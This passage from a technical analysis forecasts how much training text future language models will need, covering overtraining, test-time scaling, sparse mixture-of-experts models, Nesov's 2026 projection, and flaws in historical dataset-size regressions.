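Overtraining Llama 3 8B by a factor of 94 did not increase Meta's demand for tokens, because Meta needed the same text for its larger models. A forecaster should therefore use the overtraining factor k of the model that determines the dataset's size, usually the largest in the family.

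Three dense models in the table were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Two of them, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, are within a factor of two of the Chinchilla ratio. The third, Mistral Large 2, seems to be an exception, but Epoch lists no dataset size for it. Its token count is calculated from its estimated compute using the 6ND rule, so if the compute estimate is too high, k is too high as well.

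The value of k also depends on which optimum is used for comparison. Meta's own scaling law put the best ratio for Llama 3.1 405B at 41 tokens per parameter, slightly above the 39 Meta used, so by that law the model wasn't overtrained. A forecaster who adopts Meta's law and then adds a factor of two for overtraining would count the same extra tokens twice.

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the number of training tokens per active parameter has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year across open-weight models since 2022, and recent models are at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. If k for the largest runs rose at that rate while their compute quadrupled every year, token demand would grow by a factor of 3.5 a year instead of doubling.

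The trend is a poor guide to demand, however, because the ratio can rise without any extra text. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, and Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion a little over a year later. The ratio more than doubled, from 214 to 484, almost entirely because Kimi K2 is sparse and uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token.

### When models get several attempts

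Customers increasingly use models in ways that require more tokens per task. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and described a shift from immediate answers to multi-step reasoning after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Longer answers raise R, which raises the best k.

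Extra compute at the time of use can also improve the answers, which neither Sardana and colleagues' law nor the profit model includes. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that this leads developers away from the earlier compute-optimal ratios. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, measured the effect for one simple method, in which a model tries each problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is

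1 − (1 − p)^m

A smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. Suppose a large model solves a problem 30% of the time, and a model a quarter of its size solves it 15% of the time. Four attempts by the small model use as much compute as one by the large model, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%.

Roberts and colleagues added a term for the number of attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

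L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/m^γ

One budget limits training compute, 6ND, and a separate budget limits the compute for using the model, 2Nm. This law and a second one that predicts accuracy directly were fitted to 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The optimal amount of overtraining is far higher under both laws than under laws that consider only training.

The researchers tested the prediction by training 21 heavily overtrained models. With 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP for use, the best model on a test of predicting the last word of a passage had 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter. The budget for use allowed it 27 attempts, and it succeeded 49.9% of the time. The best compute-optimal model had 455 million parameters, which allowed about two attempts, and it succeeded 27.3% of the time. Overtrained models also scored higher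 on the other seven tests, though some scores were tiny, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of easy science questions.

These results apply only partly to large models. Counting a success whenever at least one attempt is right makes sense if something can identify the right answer, as a test suite can for computer code. For an essay or medical advice, someone has to choose between the attempts.

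The extrapolation to large runs also depends on the inference budget. Roberts and colleagues extend their laws to 10²⁵ FLOP of training with a fixed inference budget of 140 billion FLOP per token, which is one forward pass of a model with 70 billion parameters. A compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would have about 290 billion parameters, so the budget wouldn't cover even one attempt, and the law has to favour a much smaller model. A company that sells its best model for difficult research problems would probably allow a larger budget.

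### Harm to later training

Very heavy overtraining may harm a model in ways that appear only after pretraining. Developers normally fine-tune a pretrained model, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several intermediate versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was the best before fine-tuning, but afterward it scored over 2% lower on several standard tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as one trained on 1.5 trillion.

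Longer pretraining seems to make a model more fragile. In experiments with models of 15 million to 90 million parameters, Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The noise did more damage the longer the model had trained, and eventually the extra damage outweighed the gains from the additional text.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) link the damage from overtraining to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining, so the token count may not be the real cause. SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept a constant learning rate for most of its training, and the amount it forgot in fine-tuning rose suddenly when the rate began to fall. A low learning rate during fine-tuning reduced forgetting in every model they tested. Their evidence is mostly from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters,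 and they don't claim to have proved causation, but developers may be able to avoid much of the damage by adjusting learning rates.

The problem appeared in OLMo-1B only beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, roughly 125 times the Chinchilla ratio. It did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter version up to 3 trillion tokens, about 21 times the ratio. These experiments are a reason to doubt 100-fold overtraining, but not a factor of 5 or 10.

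### How much overtraining to expect in the largest runs

Villalobos and colleagues use compute-optimal training for their main forecast because they are interested in the most capable models and argue that overtraining costs too much near the frontier.

Overtraining raises the loss only modestly when k is small. According to the loss formula, fivefold overtraining at fixed compute gives the same loss as compute-optimal training with a fifth less compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the developer falls about two months behind a competitor that trains compute-optimally, but its model takes less than half as much compute per token to run. With 100-fold overtraining, the developer falls 15 months behind. A company competing to have the best model could accept a two-month delay, but probably not a 15-month one.

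Reinforcement learning is another reason to overtrain. A smaller model uses less compute to generate its attempts during this stage, so this compute adds to R before the model has any customers. If reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, R is at least 1 and the best k is at least 7, provided that a smaller model doesn't need more attempts to learn the same skills. Only half the total compute then goes to pretraining, so with k = 7 the number of tokens is √(7/2), or 1.9, times the number Equation 3 gives for the total compute.

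An overtraining factor of 2 to 10 seems reasonable for the largest runs. The lower end matches Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained before reasoning models became common. The upper end allows for more reinforcement learning and heavier use. A factor in this range would multiply the projected number of tokens by 1.4 to 3.2 and bring data exhaustion forward by 6 to 20 months. Projections based on the Chinchilla ratio are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, unless better filtering or a falling optimal ratio offsets the effect of overtraining.

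Developers may overtrain less as they approach the limit of the stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues point out that overtraining is attractive while compute is scarcer than text, and their profit model ignores the cost of gathering data. A developer that has run out of new text can still spend extra compute on a larger model, which brings the ratio of tokens to parameters back down. A demand forecast should exclude this effect, along with other effects of scarce data.

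## How sparse models change the conversion

Equation 3 applies only to dense models, but many of the largest open-weight models are sparse. In a dense model, each layer contains one large feed-forward block, which processes every token. A sparse model, or mixture-of-experts model, replaces this block with many smaller ones called experts, and a router selects a few of them to process each token.

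The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a model of this kind in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the router picks six of 384 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. As a result, the model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters to process each token.

Training compute depends on the active parameters, so the 6ND rule still works if N counts only those. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, compared this version of the rule with a fuller count that included attention and found that the two nearly matched at every level of sparsity. Using total parameters in the rule greatly overestimates compute. However, different tokens use different experts, so a sparse model can store much more than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Assuming 20 tokens per active parameter therefore underestimates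 the number of tokens needed.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used about four times as much compute on less than half as many tokens. Using V4-Pro's total parameters instead of its active parameters would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 33 times too high.

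| | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 33 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Tokens per active parameter | 670 | 2,460 |
| Tokens per total parameter | 21 | 113 |

For V4-Pro's compute, Equation 3 gives 5.7 trillion tokens. The model was trained on almost six times as many, and by the standard for dense models it is overtrained by a factor of 34. That factor reflects both real overtraining and the fact that sparse models do best with more text than dense ones.

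V4-Flash has an even higher ratio but, like the smaller Llama 3 models, adds nothing to token demand.

### What an idle parameter is worth

A simple extension of the loss formula shows why sparsity raises the best ratio. Let N be the active parameters and s the total divided by the active parameters, so that s is about 33 for V4-Pro. Suppose that a sparse model performs like a dense one with s^θ times its active parameters. If θ = 0, idle parameters are worthless, and if θ = 1, they are worth as much as active ones. The loss is then

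L = E + A/(s^θ N)^α + B/D^β

Since N × D is C/6, the effective parameters multiplied by the tokens come to s^θ × C/6. A dense model with s^θ times the compute would face exactly the same choice, so the solution is the same too:

D = √(20 × s^θ × C/6)

tokens per active parameter = 20 × s^θ

Sparsity therefore acts like extra compute. A developer who gets the benefit of six times the compute should also use six times as many tokens per active parameter, which means about 2.4 (√6) times as many tokens in total.

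If θ were 1, the best ratio would be 20 tokens per total parameter at any sparsity. V4-Pro's ratio of 21 is close to that. Three earlier sparse models in Epoch AI's table of open-weight models are also close, with ratios of 22 for DeepSeek-V3, 18 for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and 15.5 for Kimi K2. But V4-Flash's ratio is 113, and experiments suggest that idle parameters are worth much less than active ones.

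In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained a sparse model with 0.855 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters on a trillion tokens, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same text. The sparse model ended with a slightly lower loss, so it performed at least as well as a dense model with 7.1 times its active parameters. The maximum possible was 20.5 times, the ratio of its total to active parameters, which puts θ at around 0.65.

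### Experiments on the best ratio

Abnar and colleagues, at Apple, varied the share of idle experts from 0 to 98% and used compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget, they fitted a surface to the measured losses to find the best model size at each level of sparsity. As sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so it trained on more tokens, and its loss was lower.

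Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained more than 280 models with 1 to 32 experts, one of which was active for each token. At 10²⁰ FLOP, their fitted law gives an optimum of 1.7 billion parameters and 9.7 billion tokens for a dense model. With 32 experts, the optimum is 0.67 billion active parameters and 24.9 billion tokens, which raises the ratio from 5.7 to 37 tokens per active parameter. The dense ratio is well below Chinchilla's 20, possibly because the training text was highly filtered.

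Tian and colleagues compared dense models with models that use about one in 13 of their experts. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, 2026) repeated the comparison at Amazon with models of up to 79 billion total parameters and found the same trends as Abnar and colleagues.

All four studies find that the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is higher for sparse models than for dense ones, but they differ on how much higher and on how the gap changes with scale. The table shows the sparse ratio as a multiple of the dense ratio, calculated from each study's published scaling law at 10²¹ FLOP.

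| Study | Total ÷ active | Increase over dense | With more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues | 8 | 1.8× | shrinks |
| Abnar and colleagues | 30 | 2.1× | shrinks |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 8 experts | 6 | 2.3× | shrinks |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 32 experts | 22 | 4.0× | shrinks |
| Tian and colleagues | 13 (experts only) | 2.8× | grows |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 8 | 3.6× | grows |
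| Sarkar and colleagues | 30 | 7.6× | grows |

The last column matters most for a forecast, but it is the least certain. In Ludziejewski and colleagues' law, the increase for 32 experts falls from 6.6-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP to 2.4-fold at 10²² FLOP. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports the same decline, but it uses the same data, so it isn't independent evidence. If the trend continued, sparse models would need fewer tokens than dense ones above roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of V4-Pro's compute. In Tian and colleagues' law, the increase instead grows with compute and would be more than eightfold at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

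Neither extrapolation deserves much trust, because the largest run in Ludziejewski and colleagues' list used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Tian and colleagues measured the best split only up to 3 × 10²⁰. The two laws are compatible at 10²⁰ FLOP, which is inside both ranges.

Abnar and colleagues' results even conflict with each other. Their fitted surfaces show the best number of active parameters falling faster with sparsity at larger budgets, so the ratio rises further above that of dense models as budgets grow. Their formula implies the opposite, but it did rather badly on models with 98% sparsity that they had left out of the fit, so the surfaces are probably the better guide. Sarkar and colleagues' formula has weaknesses too. The data don't determine most of its constants individually, and fully dense models lie outside the range of sparsity used to calibrate it.

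### What limits sparsity

In these experiments, more sparsity always helped if compute was the only constraint. Real clusters limit how sparse models can get, and so how high the ratio can go, because a sparse model takes up more memory and its chips spend more time sending tokens to the right experts.

Sarkar and colleagues worked through an example with four servers of Nvidia B200 chips and five days of training. Under their loss law alone, the sparsest model in its range, with 98.5% of its parameters inactive, had the lowest predicted loss. Above 96% sparsity, though, the servers couldn't deliver the compute the run needed. Once they allowed for the lower utilisation of very sparse models, a less sparse model had the lowest predicted loss. A forecast of compute based on chip counts should therefore assume somewhat lower utilisation for sparse models, which slightly reduces the extra demand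 for tokens.

### How far DeepSeek-V4-Pro is overtrained

V4-Pro's overtraining factor depends on the best ratio for a dense model and on how much sparsity raises it. These are four combinations:

| Dense ratio | Increase from sparsity | Best number of tokens for V4-Pro's compute | Overtraining factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2× | 8 trillion | 17 |
| 20 | 6× | 14 trillion | 5.6 |
| 40 (Meta's law) | 6× | 20 trillion | 2.8 |
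| 20 | 33× (θ = 1) | 32 trillion | 1.0 |

The middle rows seem the most plausible. The comparison by Tian and colleagues supports a sixfold or greater increase at V4-Pro's sparsity, while a factor of 33 would require idle parameters to be as useful as active ones. With a dense ratio of 20 and a sixfold increase, sparsity and overtraining contribute about equally to the factor of 34. An overtraining factor of 3 to 6 is also within the range of 2 to 10 that seemed reasonable for the largest dense models.

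A forecaster can therefore include sparsity or use the dense optimum with a very large k, but shouldn't do both. A forecaster who applies V4-Pro's 670 tokens per active parameter to every future run assumes that developers will keep the same sparsity and amount of overtraining at thousands of times the compute.

### Nesov's projection

Vladimir Nesov's 2026 projection includes sparsity in its estimate of token demand from the start. He was projecting the size of future models, but he had to estimate the number of training tokens to do so.

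He estimates compute from electrical power. In his scenario, a leading company uses 300 megawatts to pretrain its largest model of 2026, 3 gigawatts for 2028 and 11 gigawatts for 2031. Each run lasts three months at 40% utilisation, with 8-bit arithmetic. These assumptions give 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031.

Nesov bases his assumptions about sparsity on memory limits. To generate text quickly, a model has to fit into a small number of tightly connected groups of chips, with room left over for the text it is processing. He assumes 8-fold sparsity, meaning eight total parameters for each active one, through 2027, because a model with 30-fold sparsity would need about 96 trillion parameters that year and he puts the limit at 83 trillion. Newer Nvidia systems raise the limit to 442 trillion in 2028, so he assumes 30-fold sparsity from then on.

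Nesov starts from the ratio of 40 tokens per parameter in Meta's scaling law for Llama 3. He multiplies it by 3 for 8-fold sparsity and by 6 for 30-fold sparsity, which gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter. He appears to have read both factors off graphs by Abnar and colleagues. They correspond to a θ of 0.53, so the ratio rises with roughly the square root of sparsity. The factors are higher than Abnar and colleagues' formula implies at 10²¹ FLOP, and lower than Sarkar and colleagues' formula implies.

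Equation 3, with these ratios in place of 20, gives the number of tokens. For 2028, the result is √(240 × 2 × 10²⁸ / 6) ≈ 8.9 × 10¹⁴, or about 890 trillion tokens.

| Year | Compute (FLOP) | Sparsity | Tokens wanted | Tokens wanted ÷ 200 trillion | Active parameters after adjustment | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 160 trillion | 0.8 | 1.3 trillion | at most 1 |
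| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 350 trillion | 1.7 | 3.8 trillion | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 30 | 890 trillion | 4.5 | 7.9 trillion | 2.1 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 30 | 1,800 trillion | 8.9 | 22 trillion | 3.0 |
| 2030 | 10²⁹ | 30 | 2,000 trillion | 10 | 26 trillion | 3.2 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 30 | 3,000 trillion | 15 | 48 trillion | 3.9 |

The fourth column gives the forecast demand for tokens. The last two columns show how Nesov expects developers to cope with the shortage.

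The projected number of training tokens needed grows 5.5-fold between 2026 and 2028. Growth in compute contributes a factor of 3.9, and the switch to sparser models contributes the remaining factor of 1.4. After 2028, sparsity stays the same and compute grows more slowly, so the number of tokens grows only about 1.5-fold a year. For the same compute, the formula for dense models gives 66 trillion tokens in 2026, 260 trillion in 2028 and 860 trillion in 2031.

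Nesov's projected shortage begins in 2027 because he assumes that a company can obtain up to 200 trillion unique tokens. At 120 tokens per active parameter, a training run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use all of them. His run for 2026 is smaller than this, and his run for 2027 is larger. Using Epoch's effective stock of 300 trillion tokens instead raises the threshold to 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is still below the 2027 run.

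However, Nesov thinks that perhaps only half of his 200 trillion tokens are text. If the training mixture is also half text, the 2027 run would need about 170 trillion text tokens and the 2028 run about 450 trillion. Demand for text would then pass 300 trillion tokens in 2028, the same year as Epoch's median.

The early compute figures may be too high, because Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10²⁶ FLOP and 8-fold sparsity, a model would need 45 trillion tokens, compared with 160 trillion in the projection. The ratio of tokens to parameters is also uncertain, and starting from Chinchilla's 20 instead of Meta's 40 would lower every estimate of tokens needed by 29%.

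### The rule for a shortfall

When a training run needs more unique text than exists, Nesov splits the shortfall equally between repeating the data and enlarging the model. If the run needs f times as many unique tokens as are available, the developer multiplies the active parameters by √f and makes √f passes through the data.

In 2028, a compute-optimal model would have 3.7 trillion active parameters and train on 890 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the supply of 200 trillion. The adjusted model is larger by a factor of 2.1, the square root of 4.5, so it would have 7.9 trillion active parameters. It would make 2.1 passes through the supply, processing fewer tokens by the same factor, so the compute stays the same. With 30-fold sparsity, it would have about 240 trillion parameters in total. By 2031, the total would reach 1.4 quadrillion, almost four times what it would be with unlimited text.

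Nesov says only that a May 2026 paper vaguely suggests an equal split. He probably means the work of Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, who trained hundreds of dense models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters with up to 16 passes through the data. They added a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, with U unique tokens and R passes after the first, the penalty is

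P × R × N/U

where P is a constant. Repetition does more harm to larger models and smaller datasets, so the best response to scarce text is a compromise between the two.

Three of their tests can be used to check Nesov's rule. In each, the ordinary Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated tokens as new, shows what a developer with unlimited text would do.

| Unique tokens and compute (FLOP) | Chinchilla formula | Nesov's equal split | Lovelace and colleagues' law |
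|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280 million parameters, 12 passes | 970 million, 3.5 passes | 700 million, 5 passes |
| 500 million, 10¹⁹ | 390 million parameters, 8 passes | 1.1 billion, 2.8 passes | 700 million, 5 passes |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million parameters, 10 passes | 2.2 billion, 3.2 passes | 2.2 billion, 3 passes |

The equal split is almost exactly right in the third case and enlarges the model too much in the other two. Lovelace and colleagues trained the models that each law recommended, and the ones their own law recommended did best every time. So Nesov's rule works as a rough approximation for small dense models.

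The rule may work less well for severe data shortages. Under it, the number of passes always increases with compute, whereas in Lovelace and colleagues' law the number eventually falls. For 500 million tokens, doubling the compute already reduces it from five to three. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises Lovelace and colleagues for using the same training settings at every scale, so better tuning could change their recommendations.

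Nobody knows whether the penalty for repeating data in a sparse model depends on its active or its total parameters. In experiments on a billion unique tokens, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that the loss of dense models was lowest after about 4.5 × (U/N)^0.51 passes, where U is the number of unique tokens and N is the number of parameters. For Nesov's 2031 model, that is about nine passes if N is the active parameters and fewer than two if it is the total. Nesov expects 3.9 passes, which would be harmless in the first case and too many in the second.

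### Objections and replies

One reader was amazed that the projection has models growing from 10 trillion total parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028. Nesov replied that the 24-fold increase overstates the change, because compute grows only 15-fold. Active parameters grow sixfold, partly because of the data shortage, and higher sparsity accounts for the remaining factor of four.

Another asked why Nesov assumes 3 to 4 gigawatts for a leading company when an interview had put Anthropic at 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Nesov answered that the larger figure includes data centres where cloud companies run Anthropic's models for customers, while he counts only the compute that a company controls itself and could use for training.

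The longest disagreement was about whether the leading American companies will match the roughly 30-fold sparsity of models that Chinese developers already train. Nesov thinks the Chinese models are so sparse because their developers lack compute and serve them on systems with room for about a trillion parameters. He argues that, for a fixed total number of parameters, a model with more active parameters is better, though it costs more to train and run. High sparsity also requires more text, so it helps less when text is scarce. This last argument applies to his own forecast too, because developers who run short of text after 2027 might stay below 30-fold sparsity and therefore want fewer tokens.

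The commenter became more open to lower sparsity for the largest models but doubted the limit of 200 trillion tokens. Outsiders don't know how much data the leading companies have, and it could include large amounts of images, video and code collected from users. More such data would postpone the shortfall in Nesov's projection even if the amount of public human text stayed the same.

The same commenter recommended the Farseer scaling law, under which the best ratio would be higher for large runs. Nesov replied that Farseer extrapolates from small runs and that he expects the ratio to be fairly stable. He acknowledged that this expectation is a prior assumption and that he applies measured ratios to runs as large as 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

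The commenter also objected on the basis of the data mixture, citing research suggesting that a token of code lowers the loss at most about half as much as a token of ordinary language. If so, 200 trillion tokens that include a lot of code would lower the loss less than 200 trillion tokens of ordinary language, and a single ratio of tokens to parameters could not describe both.

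## Extending the past growth of dataset sizes

A historical projection uses only past dataset sizes, so its result depends on which models the forecaster includes and on whether all the sizes measure the same thing.

### The 2024 regression

Growth by a constant factor each year looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the forecaster fits

log₁₀ D = a + b × t

where D is the dataset size and t is the publication date. The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) gained per year, and the yearly growth factor is 10^b.

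Villalobos and colleagues fitted this line to about 80 large language models from papers published between 2010 and 2024. They found a slope of 0.38, which means that dataset sizes grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. The 95% interval for the slope is 0.27 to 0.48, or a factor of 1.9 to 3.0 a year. They calculated it with a bootstrap, refitting the line to many random resamples of these models to see how much the slope varied.

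The projection uses only the slope. The fitted line runs through the middle of the data, so its value for 2024 would describe a typical model instead of the largest one. Villalobos and colleagues start from 10 trillion tokens, their round figure for the largest datasets at the time:

D(year) = 10 trillion × 2.4^(year − 2024)

| Year | Slope 0.27 | Slope 0.38 | Slope 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
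| 2026 | 35 trillion | 58 trillion | 91 trillion |
| 2028 | 120 trillion | 330 trillion | 830 trillion |
| 2030 | 420 trillion | 1,900 trillion | 7,600 trillion |

With the median slope, the largest dataset passes a quadrillion tokens in 2029 and is 190 times its 2024 size by 2030.

The projected dates depend less on the starting point than on the growth rate. Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, was already trained on 15 trillion tokens. Starting the projection at that size instead of 10 trillion means it reaches each later dataset size five to six months earlier.

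Epoch's own data show that dataset sizes have grown at different rates for the largest models and for all models together. Taking the slope from all the models and the starting point from the largest ones assumes that the two rates are the same.

### How the rate depends on the sample

Epoch has published several growth rates for language datasets. In 2022, it put growth at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, based on 79 language systems going back to 1990. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) cites a 2024 Epoch page whose title gives a doubling time of about seven months. Epoch now puts growth at 3.7 times a year. The last column of the table applies each rate to the same 10 trillion tokens in 2024.

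| Estimate | OOM per year | Growth per year | Largest dataset in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, 2022 | 0.22 | 1.7× | 210 trillion |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | 0.38 | 2.4× | 1,900 trillion |
| Epoch trend page, 2024 | 0.52 | 3.3× | 12,000 trillion |
| Epoch, current page | 0.57 | 3.7× | 26,000 trillion |

The highest projection is more than 100 times the lowest. Three of the four rates lie outside the 2024 paper's 95% interval. A bootstrap measures how much the slope would vary with a different draw of similar models, but not how much it would change with a different kind of model or a different period.

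The 2022 sample included two decades of slow growth before 2014 and ended soon after Chinchilla, so it missed most of the move to larger datasets that followed. Villalobos and colleagues used data from 2010 onward and kept only large language models. Epoch's current table has about 200 entries from 2010 to August 2025, including many small research models and some models also trained on images.

The small models raise the slope. The next table covers entries that Epoch classifies as language only. It omits one doubtful figure for 2025, discussed below.

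| Year | Models | Median dataset | Largest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16 | 2 million | 130 billion |
| 2019 | 19 | 3.3 billion | 200 billion |
| 2021 | 19 | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| 2023 | 17 | 1.6 trillion | 6.2 trillion |
| 2025 (to August) | 9 | 16 trillion | 36 trillion |

From 2017 to 2025, the median dataset grew by a factor of 7.3 a year and the largest by a factor of only 2.0. In 2017, many notable language models were academic experiments. Five of the 16 used WikiText-2, a standard test collection of 2 million words of Wikipedia text. Now nearly every new model on the list is a large commercial one. The median grew faster because typical datasets were catching up with the largest, as also happened with training compute.

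The median dataset has nearly caught up with the largest, which was 65,000 times its size in 2017 and about twice its size in 2025. The median can't overtake the largest, so its growth has to slow, and a rate of 3.7 times a year is a poor guide to future demand.

Since 2021, the largest dataset has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, the same as the 2024 paper's estimate. The match is partly coincidental, because the paper's sample covers a different period and isn't limited to the largest datasets. But of the four published rates, 2.4 is the best supported for this purpose, at least up to 2025.

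Another weakness is that the models in these samples are not independent. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on an open model released in August, states that about 70% of the model's training data came from Nvidia's published Nemotron datasets. A regression would treat Motif 3 and Nvidia's own models as separate observations, and sharing data in this way makes the bootstrap interval too narrow.

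### Words and tokens

Epoch's table mixes two units. In its guidelines, *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, Epoch chose to count language data in words, because the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. It converts English at 0.75 words per token and Chinese, Japanese and Korean at 1, and describes these ratios as mainly "guesstimates". GPT-3's 499 billion tokens therefore became 374 billion words. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* has the same rule, but many entries don't follow it:

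| Model | Epoch's entry | Tokens | Apparent unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.37 trillion | 0.5 trillion | words |
| Llama 2-7B | 1.5 trillion | 2 trillion | words |
| Llama 2-70B | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | tokens |
| Falcon-180B | 2.6 trillion | 3.5 trillion | words |
| DBRX | 9 trillion | 12 trillion | words |
| Llama 3-70B | 15 trillion | 15 trillion | tokens |

For Llama 2-7B and Falcon-180B, the token counts come from dividing Epoch's compute figures by six times the number of parameters. Meta trained the two Llama 2 models listed on 2 trillion tokens each and released them on the same day, yet their listed token counts differ by a quarter.

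Epoch AI's *Changelog* mentions a June 2024 revision of the guidance on dataset sizes but no change of unit. Our World in Data, which republishes the figures, gives the unit for language models as tokens in one place and words in another.

Mixing words and tokens hardly affects the slope over a long period. If all the early entries were in words and all the late ones in tokens, total growth would be overstated by a factor of 1.33, which adds less than 0.01 OOM a year over 15 years. Over two years, it would add 0.06 OOM a year, making a true growth rate of 2.4x a year look like 2.8x. Forecasters who measure only recent growth should therefore use the developers' own token counts.

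Token counts aren't fully comparable across models, because tokenizers divide text differently. The tokenizer for Motif 3, for example, can merge several words into one token. Motif 3's developers trained the model on 12.5 trillion tokens and estimate that any other tokenizer they tested would split the same text into more than 15 trillion.

### A dataset size calculated from compute

The doubtful figure for 2025 is Epoch's entry of 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. If the figure were right, OpenAI would have trained a model far smaller than its best ones on half the effective stock of public human text.

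Epoch probably calculated the number from the model's training compute. gpt-oss-120b is sparse and uses about 5.1 billion parameters for each token. Epoch lists its compute as 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 6ND rule then gives

D = 4.9 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 5.1 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴

or 160 trillion tokens. The same calculation for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with about 3.6 billion active parameters, gives 25 trillion, close to Epoch's 23 trillion. OpenAI would have had little reason to give one of two sister models more than six times as much text as the other.

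Epoch's compute figures also cover all of training. If OpenAI spent much of the compute for gpt-oss-120b on reinforcement learning, dividing the total by the number of active parameters gives a token estimate that includes text the model generated. The estimate would also be too high if Epoch calculated compute from chip-hours and assumed higher utilisation than OpenAI achieved.

The 150 trillion figure is about four times the next largest in the table, and it comes near the end of the period, where a single point has the most influence on a regression line. A forecast that starts from the latest record would begin at 150 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. With growth of 2.4 times a year, that would make every projected date about 1.6 years earlier.

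GPT-4's entry also relies on indirect evidence. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) quotes Epoch's note on the entry. Epoch started from the rumoured 13 trillion training tokens, assumed two passes through the text and converted to words: 13 trillion × 0.75 / 2 = 4.9 trillion. A list could therefore give GPT-4's dataset as 13 trillion tokens processed, 6.5 trillion distinct tokens or 4.9 trillion words, all based on the same unconfirmed report.

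### What the counts include

The effective stock consists of public human text, but developers usually report everything they trained on. The difference can be large.

The dataset sizes in Epoch AI's database are meant to count only distinct data, but the database gives the number of passes over the data for only 809 of its 3,731 models. For the others, readers can't tell from the database whether the dataset size includes repetition.

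A model's listed dataset size can differ from the number of tokens it was trained on. Epoch lists 30 trillion tokens for both Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, Meta models that each use 17 billion parameters per token. Dividing their listed compute by 6 × 17 billion gives 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. The 30 trillion seems to be the size of Meta's data collection. Maverick seems to have trained on only part of it, while Scout probably trained on some of it more than once.

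The Llama 4 models were trained on images as well as text, so even the 30 trillion overstates Meta's demand for text. Similarly, Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2, which had already used 15.5 trillion tokens, on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. The total is about 30 trillion, but the amount of text could be much smaller.

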